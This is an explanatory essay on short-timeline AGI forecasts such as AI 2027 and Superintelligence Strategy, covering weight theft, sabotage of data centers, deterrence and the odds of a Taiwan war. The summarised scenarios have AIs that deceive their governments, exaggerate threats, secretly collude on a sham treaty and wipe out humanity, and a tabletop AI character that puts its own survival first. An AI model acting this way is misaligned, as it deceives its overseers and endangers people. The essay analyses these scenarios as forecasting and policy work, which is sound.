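# Military escalation, data-center sabotage and Taiwan in short-timeline AGI forecasts

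## The forecasts and the terms needed to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Since 2024, several researchers have published detailed forecasts that it will arrive by the end of the 2020s or soon after. Some of these forecasts also describe what the United States and China would steal and might attack along the way, and what would happen to Taiwan. People in the field call such forecasts "short-timeline" because a timeline is how long someone expects it to take for AGI to arrive. Much of the argument about these forecasts concerns sabotage. A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to wreck it, and the authors disagree about whether that possibility makes rivals cautious or pushes them toward war.

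### The technology

Superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, is AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. The forecasters expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, the rapid AI progress that follows once AI systems do most AI research. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and the better AIs they produced could do the next round of research. The paper calls fully automated AI research "intelligence recursion" and reserves "explosion" for the case where the gains come fast and don't quickly level off, which is not guaranteed.

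All this takes compute, the processing power, mostly specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI. A training run is the long computation, on many linked chips, that produces an AI model. For OpenAI's GPT-4 it took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, by the estimate of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in the scenario *AI 2027*. The product is a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. (In *AI 2027* the file runs to several terabytes and sits on a heavily guarded server.)

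A rival can therefore either steal the weights or attack the project. Theft by spies or hackers leaves the owner's copy intact but ends the owner's monopoly. An attack can target the training run, the chips and the building. Cyber sabotage damages or slows the project through its computers, openly or in secret. A kinetic strike is a physical attack, for example with missiles or drones.

### The main works

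Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He expects AI that can do any remote job by about 2027 and superintelligence roughly a year later, according to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He treats superintelligence as a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, and urges the United States to reach it first and to guard its secrets far better.

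*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. They think this standoff already exists and want governments to maintain it.

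*AI 2027* came out a month later, from a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, which trails by some months. During 2027, OpenBrain's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040* (2026), in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Despite its title, it belongs with the short-timeline works, because superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. In an interview that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the median date for full automation of AI research at the end of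 2028.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

A short-timeline scenario turns a forecast such as "AGI around 2027" into a dated story of what companies and governments would do, month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, and then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts, and on comments from more than 100 people. They argue that writing out the whole scenario made them notice connections they would otherwise have missed, and they compare this work to the US military's war games over Taiwan. Readers can also check a dated story against events more easily than a vague warning.

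Readers can't infer from *AI 2027* how likely its scenario is. Its authors describe it as "one of many possible futures", and each added detail makes the full scenario less likely. A chain of ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. The date is also less certain than the title suggests. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. They also thought the leap from automated engineering to superhuman AI could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The two endings shouldn't be read as equally likely, because the authors finished the race ending first and then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

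The military episodes deserve more caution than the technical ones. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping American export controls on AI chips. That record is impressive, but it mostly concerns technology. *AI 2027* could extrapolate compute and benchmark scores along trend lines for 2025 and 2026, but it had to rely on judgment and role-play for how a frightened government would act, because there was no trend line for that. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that events were roughly following *AI 2027*. One of the exceptions was that the Trump administration had been more willing to stand up to the leading AI company than the scenario predicted.

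A scenario is not usually a plan. *AI 2027* says outright that it recommends nothing. *AI 2040* is also a scenario, but the AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and *AI 2040* gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Much of it is still forecast, because everything beyond the key recommendations describes the expected result if governments adopted them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote parts of *AI 2040*, offers a rule for reading the new scenario in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): America makes only good choices, and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America. The Chinese moves in *AI 2040* are therefore predictions, while the American ones are largely advice.

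### Why data centers and Taiwan

Data centers and Taiwan matter to all four works because the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, need enormous numbers of advanced chips. The chips must exchange data constantly during training, so companies pack them into a small number of very large buildings. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the biggest, an Amazon site at New Carlisle that serves Anthropic, can supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These figures are rough, and another Epoch AI listing ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

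Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI learns of candidate sites from company announcements, news reports and other public sources, then studies each one through satellite images and permit records, and sometimes infers its power from visible cooling equipment. An attacker can take a large cluster of chips offline by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. However, as of September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer held only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A single data center can also serve customers and train several models at once. An attacker who wanted to stop a particular training run would first have to find out where it was.

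Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design their leading AI chips for these advanced processes, according to Epoch AI. TSMC also essentially controls the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and a fight over the island would also put the supply of AI chips at stake. In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials who are short of compute raise the idea of a blockade or a full invasion. A blockade stops traffic to a territory by military force. A quarantine, a milder option that analysts often discuss for Taiwan, restricts traffic in the name of law enforcement.

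### Terms from military strategy

The strategic terms predate AI. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, and it takes two forms. Deterrence by punishment works by threatening to harm the opponent afterwards. During the Cold War, neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, but each could destroy the other in response, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). The threat depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive a first attack and retaliate. Deterrence by denial works by convincing the opponent that the act will fail. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles, would have been an example if it had produced a leakproof shield, but it never did.

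MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment, because a state that reached for dominance would lose the AI project it needed to achieve it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for punishment, in the form of threats against a rival's other assets.

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. According to the same paper, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy who seems about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Bombing a data center in the middle of a training run would normally be preventive, since no attack is imminent. The AI literature uses these terms loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues write of both "preventive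 sabotage" and "preemptive attack" for much the same kind of act. The difference matters because a government that strikes preventively is acting on a forecast that may be wrong.

An escalation ladder is the ordered series of steps from mild hostile acts to general war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers considered air strikes on the Soviet missile sites and an invasion of the island. Kennedy chose a milder step and had the navy turn back ships carrying weapons. That gave the Soviet leadership time to withdraw the missiles and kept the harsher steps in reserve. A ladder restrains the two sides only to the extent that they rank its steps in roughly the same order. For AI there is no such shared understanding yet, including on whether ruining a training run counts as spying, vandalism or an act of war.

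### The central disagreement

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, provided that governments maintain that threat. A state has little reason to seek a monopoly on superintelligence, because it must assume that competitors will disable its project before completion. The result could be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. The researchers think this stalemate takes hold without lengthy treaty negotiations, once each side recognizes its situation.

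*AI 2040* expresses much less confidence that a standoff can keep the peace without a negotiated deal. Kokotajlo ranks a third world war among the five biggest problems that superintelligence brings, because the balance of power would swing toward whichever country got there first. In one side scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the United States sabotages Chinese AI after talks fail, and the two countries slide into conflict. Yet the group still wants data centers to be vulnerable to attack. Under its preferred deal, new ones might be built in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed if the agreement collapsed. Both proposals would therefore keep AI projects vulnerable, but they differ on how far vulnerability can keep the peace before the two governments have struck a deal.

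The forecasts also share the premise that a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage. This would give a government a strong reason to stop its rival, and the rival an equally strong reason to resist. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that pursuing such an advantage could tempt others to act "before their window closes". Whether sabotage leads to escalation then depends heavily on how the victim responds. A government that has just lost a training run might conclude that its bid was hopeless, or it might retaliate.

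## AI 2027: theft, cyber retaliation and plans for strikes

The conflict in *AI 2027* starts with China's shortage of chips. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. It comes from smuggled Taiwanese chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. According to the scenario's footnotes, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, this compute equals three million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024), twice what China had a year earlier. DeepCent is still about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, nationalizes Chinese AI research and starts building a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there.

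In the AI 2027 scenario, some Chinese Communist Party members favor blockading or invading Taiwan to eliminate the West's advantage in chips. China does neither in 2026, and its intelligence agencies concentrate on stealing OpenBrain's model weights.

### The theft and the American response

The spies have to decide when to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. They think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Stealing the current model, Agent-1, would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. If they wait for a better model, OpenBrain's security might improve so much that they can no longer get in.

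In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies hold out for a more advanced model to steal. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, or AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more compute. In February the company shows the model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. One copy of Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once.

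That same month Beijing orders the theft, which succeeds. OpenBrain detects it and alerts the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Russia also tries and fails, because it started too late.

The President retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent, but they "fail to do serious, immediate damage." By then 40% of China's AI compute is at Tianwan, where the Chinese have cut the machines off from outside networks and isolated parts of the project from one another. The footnotes suggest that the Americans leave the other 60% alone because much of it is scattered among small clusters or used for jobs such as social media recommendations, so destroying it would hurt Chinese internet companies more than DeepCent. It is far from settled whether a real site could hold out this well against a government's best hackers.

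Both governments then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. This is the closest the two militaries come to a confrontation in the first half of the story, and AI 2027 describes it in part of one sentence.

The stolen model does not let China catch up. OpenBrain still has about twice DeepCent's compute, and in August DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace. China's best chance to steal a model has also passed, because American security is now much tighter.

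### The balance in August 2027

By August the White House understands that AIs are doing most of the research that leads to better AIs. Defense officials start to seriously consider whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. These questions were hypothetical a year earlier.

*AI 2027* gives the United States a large lead. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. China's one advantage is that a single project now uses nearly all its compute, more than half of which is at Tianwan. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AIs speed up its algorithmic research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain.

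OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent is worth roughly 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic research. DeepCent in August is about where OpenBrain was in June, when OpenBrain reached a tenfold research speedup, and between those months OpenBrain worked at 10 to 25 times the old human pace. Total progress is slower, because about half of it has historically come from adding compute, which AI researchers don't speed up. The gap also widens every week that OpenBrain's speedup stays higher. Chinese leaders can see this, and new American export controls make it harder for them to get the chips they would need to catch up.

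The White House draws up plans in case its lead comes under threat. It could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to take the data centers of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. As a final option, officials ask the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centers. The stronger side would be launching a preventive strike to stay ahead.

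Tianwan is an awkward target for such a plan because it is next to what AI 2027 calls the largest nuclear power plant in the world. A strike looks efficient because more than half of China's AI compute is there, but AI 2027 doesn't discuss what it might do to the plant or how China would respond.

The Chinese discussion is more urgent. The less hawkish officials suggest another attempt to steal weights, perhaps by getting people inside a data center. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of the AI chips that America uses. China also has an interest in an arms control treaty because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats get nowhere. American officials have considered treaties too, and large data centers would at least be easy to find, but most prefer to try to extend their lead.

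In October, OpenBrain researchers find signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. They want to take it out of use. Their opponents reply that slowing down would lose the lead unless America either sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take kinetic strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. AI 2027 says both options "seem extreme and unlikely." A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep racing in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

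### The race ending

If the committee votes to race, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, a successor loyal to Agent-4. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The General Secretary now understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him fear misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President against stopping while winning, and he agrees.

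In *AI 2027*, China doesn't attack, even though its leaders have just lost their last peaceful way out and expect that America could soon overthrow them. The scenario gives no reason for this, which is probably the weakest point in its military story. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the scenario more broadly for playing down the chance of a war over Taiwan.

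An arms race follows in 2028. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build new missiles, drones and interceptors and to prepare a nuclear first strike. China's AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries give their AIs more control of their militaries and economies, and by the end of the year their factories are making a million robots a month. AI 2027 lists weapons that such a buildup might produce. Undersea drones could follow enemy nuclear submarines and wait for an order to destroy them all at once, which would threaten the other side's second-strike capability. Spies could release small autonomous drones near data centers and military bases.

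Neither country uses any of this against the other. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the buildup and replace both AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to promote the success of both countries. The agreement is a sham that hides a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

This ending offers little evidence about how human leaders would behave if they were frightened, because from 2028 on, AIs that want a buildup advise both governments and exaggerate the threat to get it.

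### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model that its researchers can monitor. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 its AI and DeepCent's are about equally capable. But the President has used the Defense Production Act as planned, so OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent.

Cyber sabotage has a larger effect in this ending than it did in February 2027, though still a small one. *AI 2027* describes a deadlock in which both sides hack each other with partial success. American attacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25%, so that a year's work takes 16 months. Much of the delay comes from the precautions, since DeepCent has to test its training data repeatedly for tampering. OpenBrain loses less time. By February 2028 it has pulled ahead again and has hundreds of thousands of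 AI agents looking for ways to disrupt Tianwan, and DeepCent's slowdown reaches 40%, or 20 months for a year's work.

Sabotage on this scale doesn't restrain either side. China fears that America's compute will give it a lead nobody can overcome, wants both sides to slow down, and considers going to war if they don't. *AI 2027* adds that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. A footnote cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, for the argument that the logic of mutual assured destruction partly applies to AGI. The citation is an odd fit, because they expect restraint and each side in this scenario keeps racing while it sabotages the other.

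Diplomats consider war, a full pause, a merged international project and an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers think they could verify a deal with tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips. Neither government trusts the devices enough, and neither wants to appear to give in. They do nothing, except that the United States tightens its export controls again.

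In February the American AI, by then better than top experts at nearly everything, sets out three strategies for the President:

- The first is to keep its AIs bottled up, which would let China get ahead.
- The second is to race hard until America can crush China militarily or bring it down from within. China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and it is already making vague threats.
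- The third is a deal that gives each side most of what it wants.

The President chooses to race, which is the most dangerous decision any human makes in the scenario. It is a gamble that China won't fight, or that if it does, "a deal can probably be made before it goes nuclear."

The gamble succeeds because of a deal that nobody in the White House planned. In July 2028, China's AI approaches America's AI without its government's knowledge. China's AI is misaligned, cares nothing for China, and mostly wants resources in space. The two AIs agree that America's side will get most of those resources and China's AI the rest, plus a few percent more if it lets America overthrow the Chinese government. They write a public treaty as a decoy. Under it, both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only AIs committed to the treaty, and these chips secretly enforce the real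 deal. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup aided by drones, followed by elections. Other countries join a world government that America obviously controls.

Neither ending of AI 2027 includes a kinetic strike on a data center, a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan. The story contains theft, hacking, troop movements and plans for strikes, but China never carries out its one serious threat of war.

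### War, a deal or effective surrender

AI 2027 concludes that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender." Unless something intervenes, the leading country will build up a decisive advantage in technology and arms. Other countries can foresee this, so they push for an agreement while they still have bargaining power. If the leader refuses, they must either fight or accept whatever it later decides to do with them, and some may prefer to fight.

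Two of the three outcomes, a deal and surrender, overlap in both endings. In the slowdown ending, China gets a treaty that both countries celebrate, but two years later its government is gone. The deal was in practice a surrender, which Chinese leaders didn't realize when they made it. In the race ending, both governments sign a deal, and both have effectively surrendered to their AIs. AI 2027 never depicts the third outcome, war.

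The argument also depends on the lead becoming decisive. If the weaker side could keep its nuclear deterrent, or if AI progress leveled off before the leader could win, the two countries might go on competing for years. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also lead to something other than the three listed outcomes, a lasting stalemate. *AI 2027* leaves little room for that, because sabotage there delays DeepCent by months and OpenBrain by even less, and a stalemate would require sabotage that could stop either project.

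The AI Futures Project has since endorsed the deal in *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, said the deal would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Why a side about to lose might strike

Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own opinions and not the team's, uses a simplified version of the early nuclear age to explain why a country might launch a desperate attack. If America has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, America wins every conflict. If Russia learned that America would have them next year, it could either surrender or try something desperate to wreck the American program.

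The leading country is also tempted to strike first. If America has the bomb and expects Russia to get it next year, America can strike now and win, or lose its advantage and live through the whole Cold War. Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann favored striking in 1947. Alexander calls the logic sound but thinks America declined because its leaders "weren't psychos."

Alexander thinks superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense, and that it might be easier to use, because a leader would have fewer moral qualms about a bloodless regime change than about a nuclear attack. If everyone could see that America would reach superintelligence three months before China, China would have a short time to decide whether to accept defeat or do something dramatic. His example, given with a question mark, is "kinetic strikes on US data centers." At best, he says, the same period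 would be an opportunity for a peaceful international project, though he leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

The Soviet response to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 doesn't fit the analogy neatly. The Soviets spied on the American program, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and built their own bomb, but they neither surrendered nor attacked the program. This history may be a poor guide to AI, because America had few bombs at first and a superintelligence could move much faster. But then the argument depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into usable power, which the nuclear example can't settle.

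In *AI 2027*, China has the stronger motive to strike first but the harder targets. OpenBrain's computing is spread over several campuses around the United States, joined by fiber-optic cable, so China would have to hit a number of sites on the American mainland, while more than half of China's own AI compute is in one place. The difficulty of hitting the American sites might explain why Chinese hawks in the story talk about Taiwan rather than American data centers, though *AI 2027* doesn't say so.

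Alexander also mentions that a reliable AI lie detector for humans could make the deal easier, because governments might sign agreements they would otherwise never trust. But officials may be able to get around even a perfect detector by hiding the real plan from their President and then sending the President to take the test.

### The war games behind the story

The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking part in one session. About a dozen players, with experience in fields such as AI and national security, join a facilitator from the project and try to achieve their characters' goals. One plays the US President, another plays the chief of staff, and a single player represents the entire AI safety community. Each round takes 30 minutes and covers a few months, with AI improving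 at the pace set in *AI 2027*.

Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its values. A bad roll gave him a character that wasn't evil but was supposed to put its own survival above the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted. The dice represent the organizers' belief that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the intended values.

Games like this are good at revealing moves that a lone writer would miss. In one later exercise, China's player cared deeply about the dangers of AI and pushed for a pause, but had very little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't want to stop. That matches the failed overtures in the written scenario. In the same game, conventional missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's compute. Taiwan immediately became more important, because a month of its chip production now equaled a larger share of the remaining compute. Kokotajlo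 thought afterwards that China could have played more boldly. China's player had little time, since the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

The games are weaker evidence about real governments. The facilitators fix the speed of AI progress in advance, so no game can show whether that speed is realistic. The same team designed the exercises and wrote the scenario, so it isn't surprising when the two agree. Whoever plays China has to guess how Chinese leaders would think, probably without having met any of them. Players' accounts describe single games, so outsiders can't tell from them how often games end in war. One commenter under *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team to publish the rules, which would at least let others run the exercise with different assumptions and compare results.

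### How the dates have moved

In the scenario, the superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. According to the text Manuel reposted, team members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2028 to 2030 at publication. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved later, to around 2030, because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. By July 2026 it had moved earlier again, with a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. The scenario puts that stage about five months after the superhuman coder, so Kokotajlo is now near the early end of the team's original range. The group's default date for superintelligence has moved later more clearly, from December 2027 in *AI 2027* to 2030 in *AI 2040* if there is no agreement to slow down.

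A delay of a year or two would change some of the military details. China would have more time to improve its chips, and both sides would have more time to harden their data centers or negotiate. The speed of AI's final advance probably matters more. At the slow end of AI 2027's range, the events of 2027 would take about five years. A two-month lead would then be worth much less, so there would be less to gain from a strike to erase it.

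As of December 2026, the only hostile episode in AI 2027 whose date has passed is the first, the talk in Beijing about blockading or invading Taiwan. Outsiders cannot check whether a private conversation like that took place. The theft of the weights, which the scenario places in February 2027, would be easier to confirm.

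## How likely a Taiwan blockade or invasion is before 2030

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider attacking Taiwan because they are losing the AI race. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that most AI forecasts assume a war over the island would be about AI. It argues that China might well attack for other reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously.

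Those reasons are familiar to people who study China. China is expanding its armed forces quickly, building barges for beach landings and practicing landings with civilian ferries. Its leaders may expect to lose ground to the United States as growth slows and the population ages. Xi Jinping, 72 when the post appeared, would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

The post criticizes forecasters for leaving the chance of a war over Taiwan out of their estimates without telling readers, though it doesn't predict one itself. For example, the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts don't mention a Taiwan conflict, and in another scenario China blockades the island only in 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI. The criticism is fair, but it matters less if AGI arrives soon. At the time of the post, some *AI 2027* forecasters had medians for superintelligence in the 2030s, and the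 post concedes that anyone confident of an earlier date should give its argument less weight. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, which leaves about two years in which a war unrelated to AI could come first.

Such a war would still matter for the sabotage of AI projects. If leaders recognized the importance of AGI during the fighting, the post predicts attacks on chip factories and data centers and little chance of coordination. In peacetime, the risk of starting a war discourages a government from bombing a rival's data center, but that restraint would be much weaker if the two were already at war.

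### Where the 2027 date comes from

Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that Xi had told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, to be ready by its centennial in 2027 to carry out five joint campaigns, chief among them a landing on Taiwan. He was speaking in *Report Launch* (2025), a panel discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The date caught on in Washington after Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top American commander in the region, warned Congress in 2021 about the next six years. According to Fox News, people often call this period the "Davidson Window."

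Commanders use a readiness date to decide what to buy and what to practice. A leader who hasn't decided to invade might still want the ability to do so, either to threaten Taiwan or to respond if it formally declared independence. An attack could also come before that date. Swift was as worried about an attack on the day Davidson testified as about one in 2027, and thinks the testimony put "an undue focus on 2027." Most specialists seem to agree. In a late 2023 CSIS survey of 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts, Lin, Hart and colleagues found that only 13% of the Americans and 6% of the Taiwanese thought the 2027 goals would affect a Chinese decision to quarantine, blockade or invade.

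American intelligence agencies' public Annual Threat Assessment of March 18, 2026 similarly says that China's leadership has no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no "fixed timeline for achieving unification," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026). It adds that Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would "carry a high risk of failure," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

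This finding is narrower than some of the headlines about it, because it covers only current plans for an invasion in one particular year. It doesn't rule out a blockade, an invasion in 2029 or a sudden decision in a crisis. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the finding appeared to retreat from a Pentagon projection from the year before, at a time when President Trump was taking a softer line on China. The public version doesn't include the agencies' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change reflects new intelligence. The finding still deserves a lot of weight, because the agencies see evidence that other forecasters don't.

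Xi's purge of his generals also makes an early attack less likely. By March 2026, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the country's top anti-corruption official, remained on the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argued that China might be losing both its ability to attack and its sense of urgency. The next full commission is due at the party congress in late 2027. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* mentions a more worrying interpretation, that Xi was removing generals who hadn't fully committed to the 2027 goal. Both interpretations could be right. The purge weakens the command now, but the new generals may be less willing to tell Xi that a plan won't work.

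### From Justice Mission 2025 to the unannounced drills

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan. At the end of the month China held a two-day exercise around the island, Justice Mission 2025, in which its forces rehearsed blockading major ports and fired live rockets into nearby waters. It was one of the largest Chinese naval deployments up to then, and China hasn't announced a named drill against Taiwan since.

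Arms sales remained the main dispute in 2026. In May, Xi told Trump in Beijing that a misstep over Taiwan could push their countries toward direct confrontation (Noury, 2026, *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan*). The United States then paused a $14 billion arms package, and Trump called such sales a "very good negotiating chip" (Lai and Mistreanu, 2026, *Taiwan is watching closely as Xi and Trump meet*). Some of Trump's advisers left the summit fearing a Chinese move within five years, according to an Axios report cited by Kapper (2026, *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*). In September, China threatened to cancel the next summit if Washington approved new sales first (The Straits Times, 2026, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*). Xi did travel to Washington later that month.

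Early in November, China massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels across the western Pacific without announcing an exercise. A senior Taiwanese security official said the naval deployment was larger than in the Justice Mission 2025 exercise and included simulated attacks on Taiwan's cities (Lee and Blanchard, 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*). Fleets from three regional commands worked together, which the official took as a sign that China was rehearsing a blockade as well as broader operations in the Pacific. But *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) argues that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

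The monthly figures are also less alarming than the headlines. Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights near the island in November, the most of any month in 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025 (Connell, 2026, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*). It counted none on November 28, when it held local elections. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win the national elections in 2028. That could make Beijing see peaceful unification as further off, although Xi's major speech on Taiwan in November called for peaceful unification and didn't mention force.

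Drills are weak evidence of whether China intends to attack, because it also uses them to train and to apply pressure. But they shorten the warning Taiwan would get. If 100 ships regularly gather nearby, the start of a real blockade could look like another exercise.

### What each form of attack would demand

A quarantine would require the least of China. Its coast guard and maritime militia could board a few ships in the name of Chinese law, and most commercial shippers would then stay away without any shots being fired. Swift pointed out that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. Since Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, it could describe even a heavily armed operation as a domestic matter, perhaps citing a breach of Chinese rules on making or exporting chips. China's coast guard already practices some of this. It carried out two law-enforcement patrols in Taiwan's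 exclusive economic zone east of the island in November, and Connell counts 72 coast guard incursions in 2026 through the end of that month.

The risk in a quarantine comes mainly from the response to it. If Taiwan's navy escorted merchant ships and drove off China's coast guard, China would have to back down or send warships.

A blockade would require China to use its navy and air force for weeks or months and be ready to sink civilian ships. Other countries would have time to organize, though they might not use it. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities told the CSIS panel that a coalition would be hard to build, because many countries could send their ships further out to sea. She also warned that Taiwan has prepared for an invasion with weapons that wouldn't help much against a blockade.

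An invasion is the most demanding option. China would have to land an army, capture a port or airfield, and keep its troops supplied under fire. It would also have to decide at the outset whether to hit American bases in Japan and Guam, because aircraft from those bases could sink its landing ships. An invasion could settle Taiwan's status, but a failed one might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

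Experts generally consider a quarantine most likely, followed by a blockade and then an invasion. The experts surveyed by Lin and colleagues thought a quarantine was the most likely way for China to coerce Taiwan within five years. If Beijing wanted to force unification immediately, 80% thought a violent blockade by the PLA was likely. A third of the Taiwanese experts worried that a blockade would probably escalate into an invasion. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of published scenarios by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, found that the writers all considered an invasion less likely than a blockade.

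### The CSIS war games

CSIS has run war games of both an invasion and a blockade. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian 2023) describes 24 runs of an invasion game set in 2026. In most runs, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, but the American side lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. China also lost heavily, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy.

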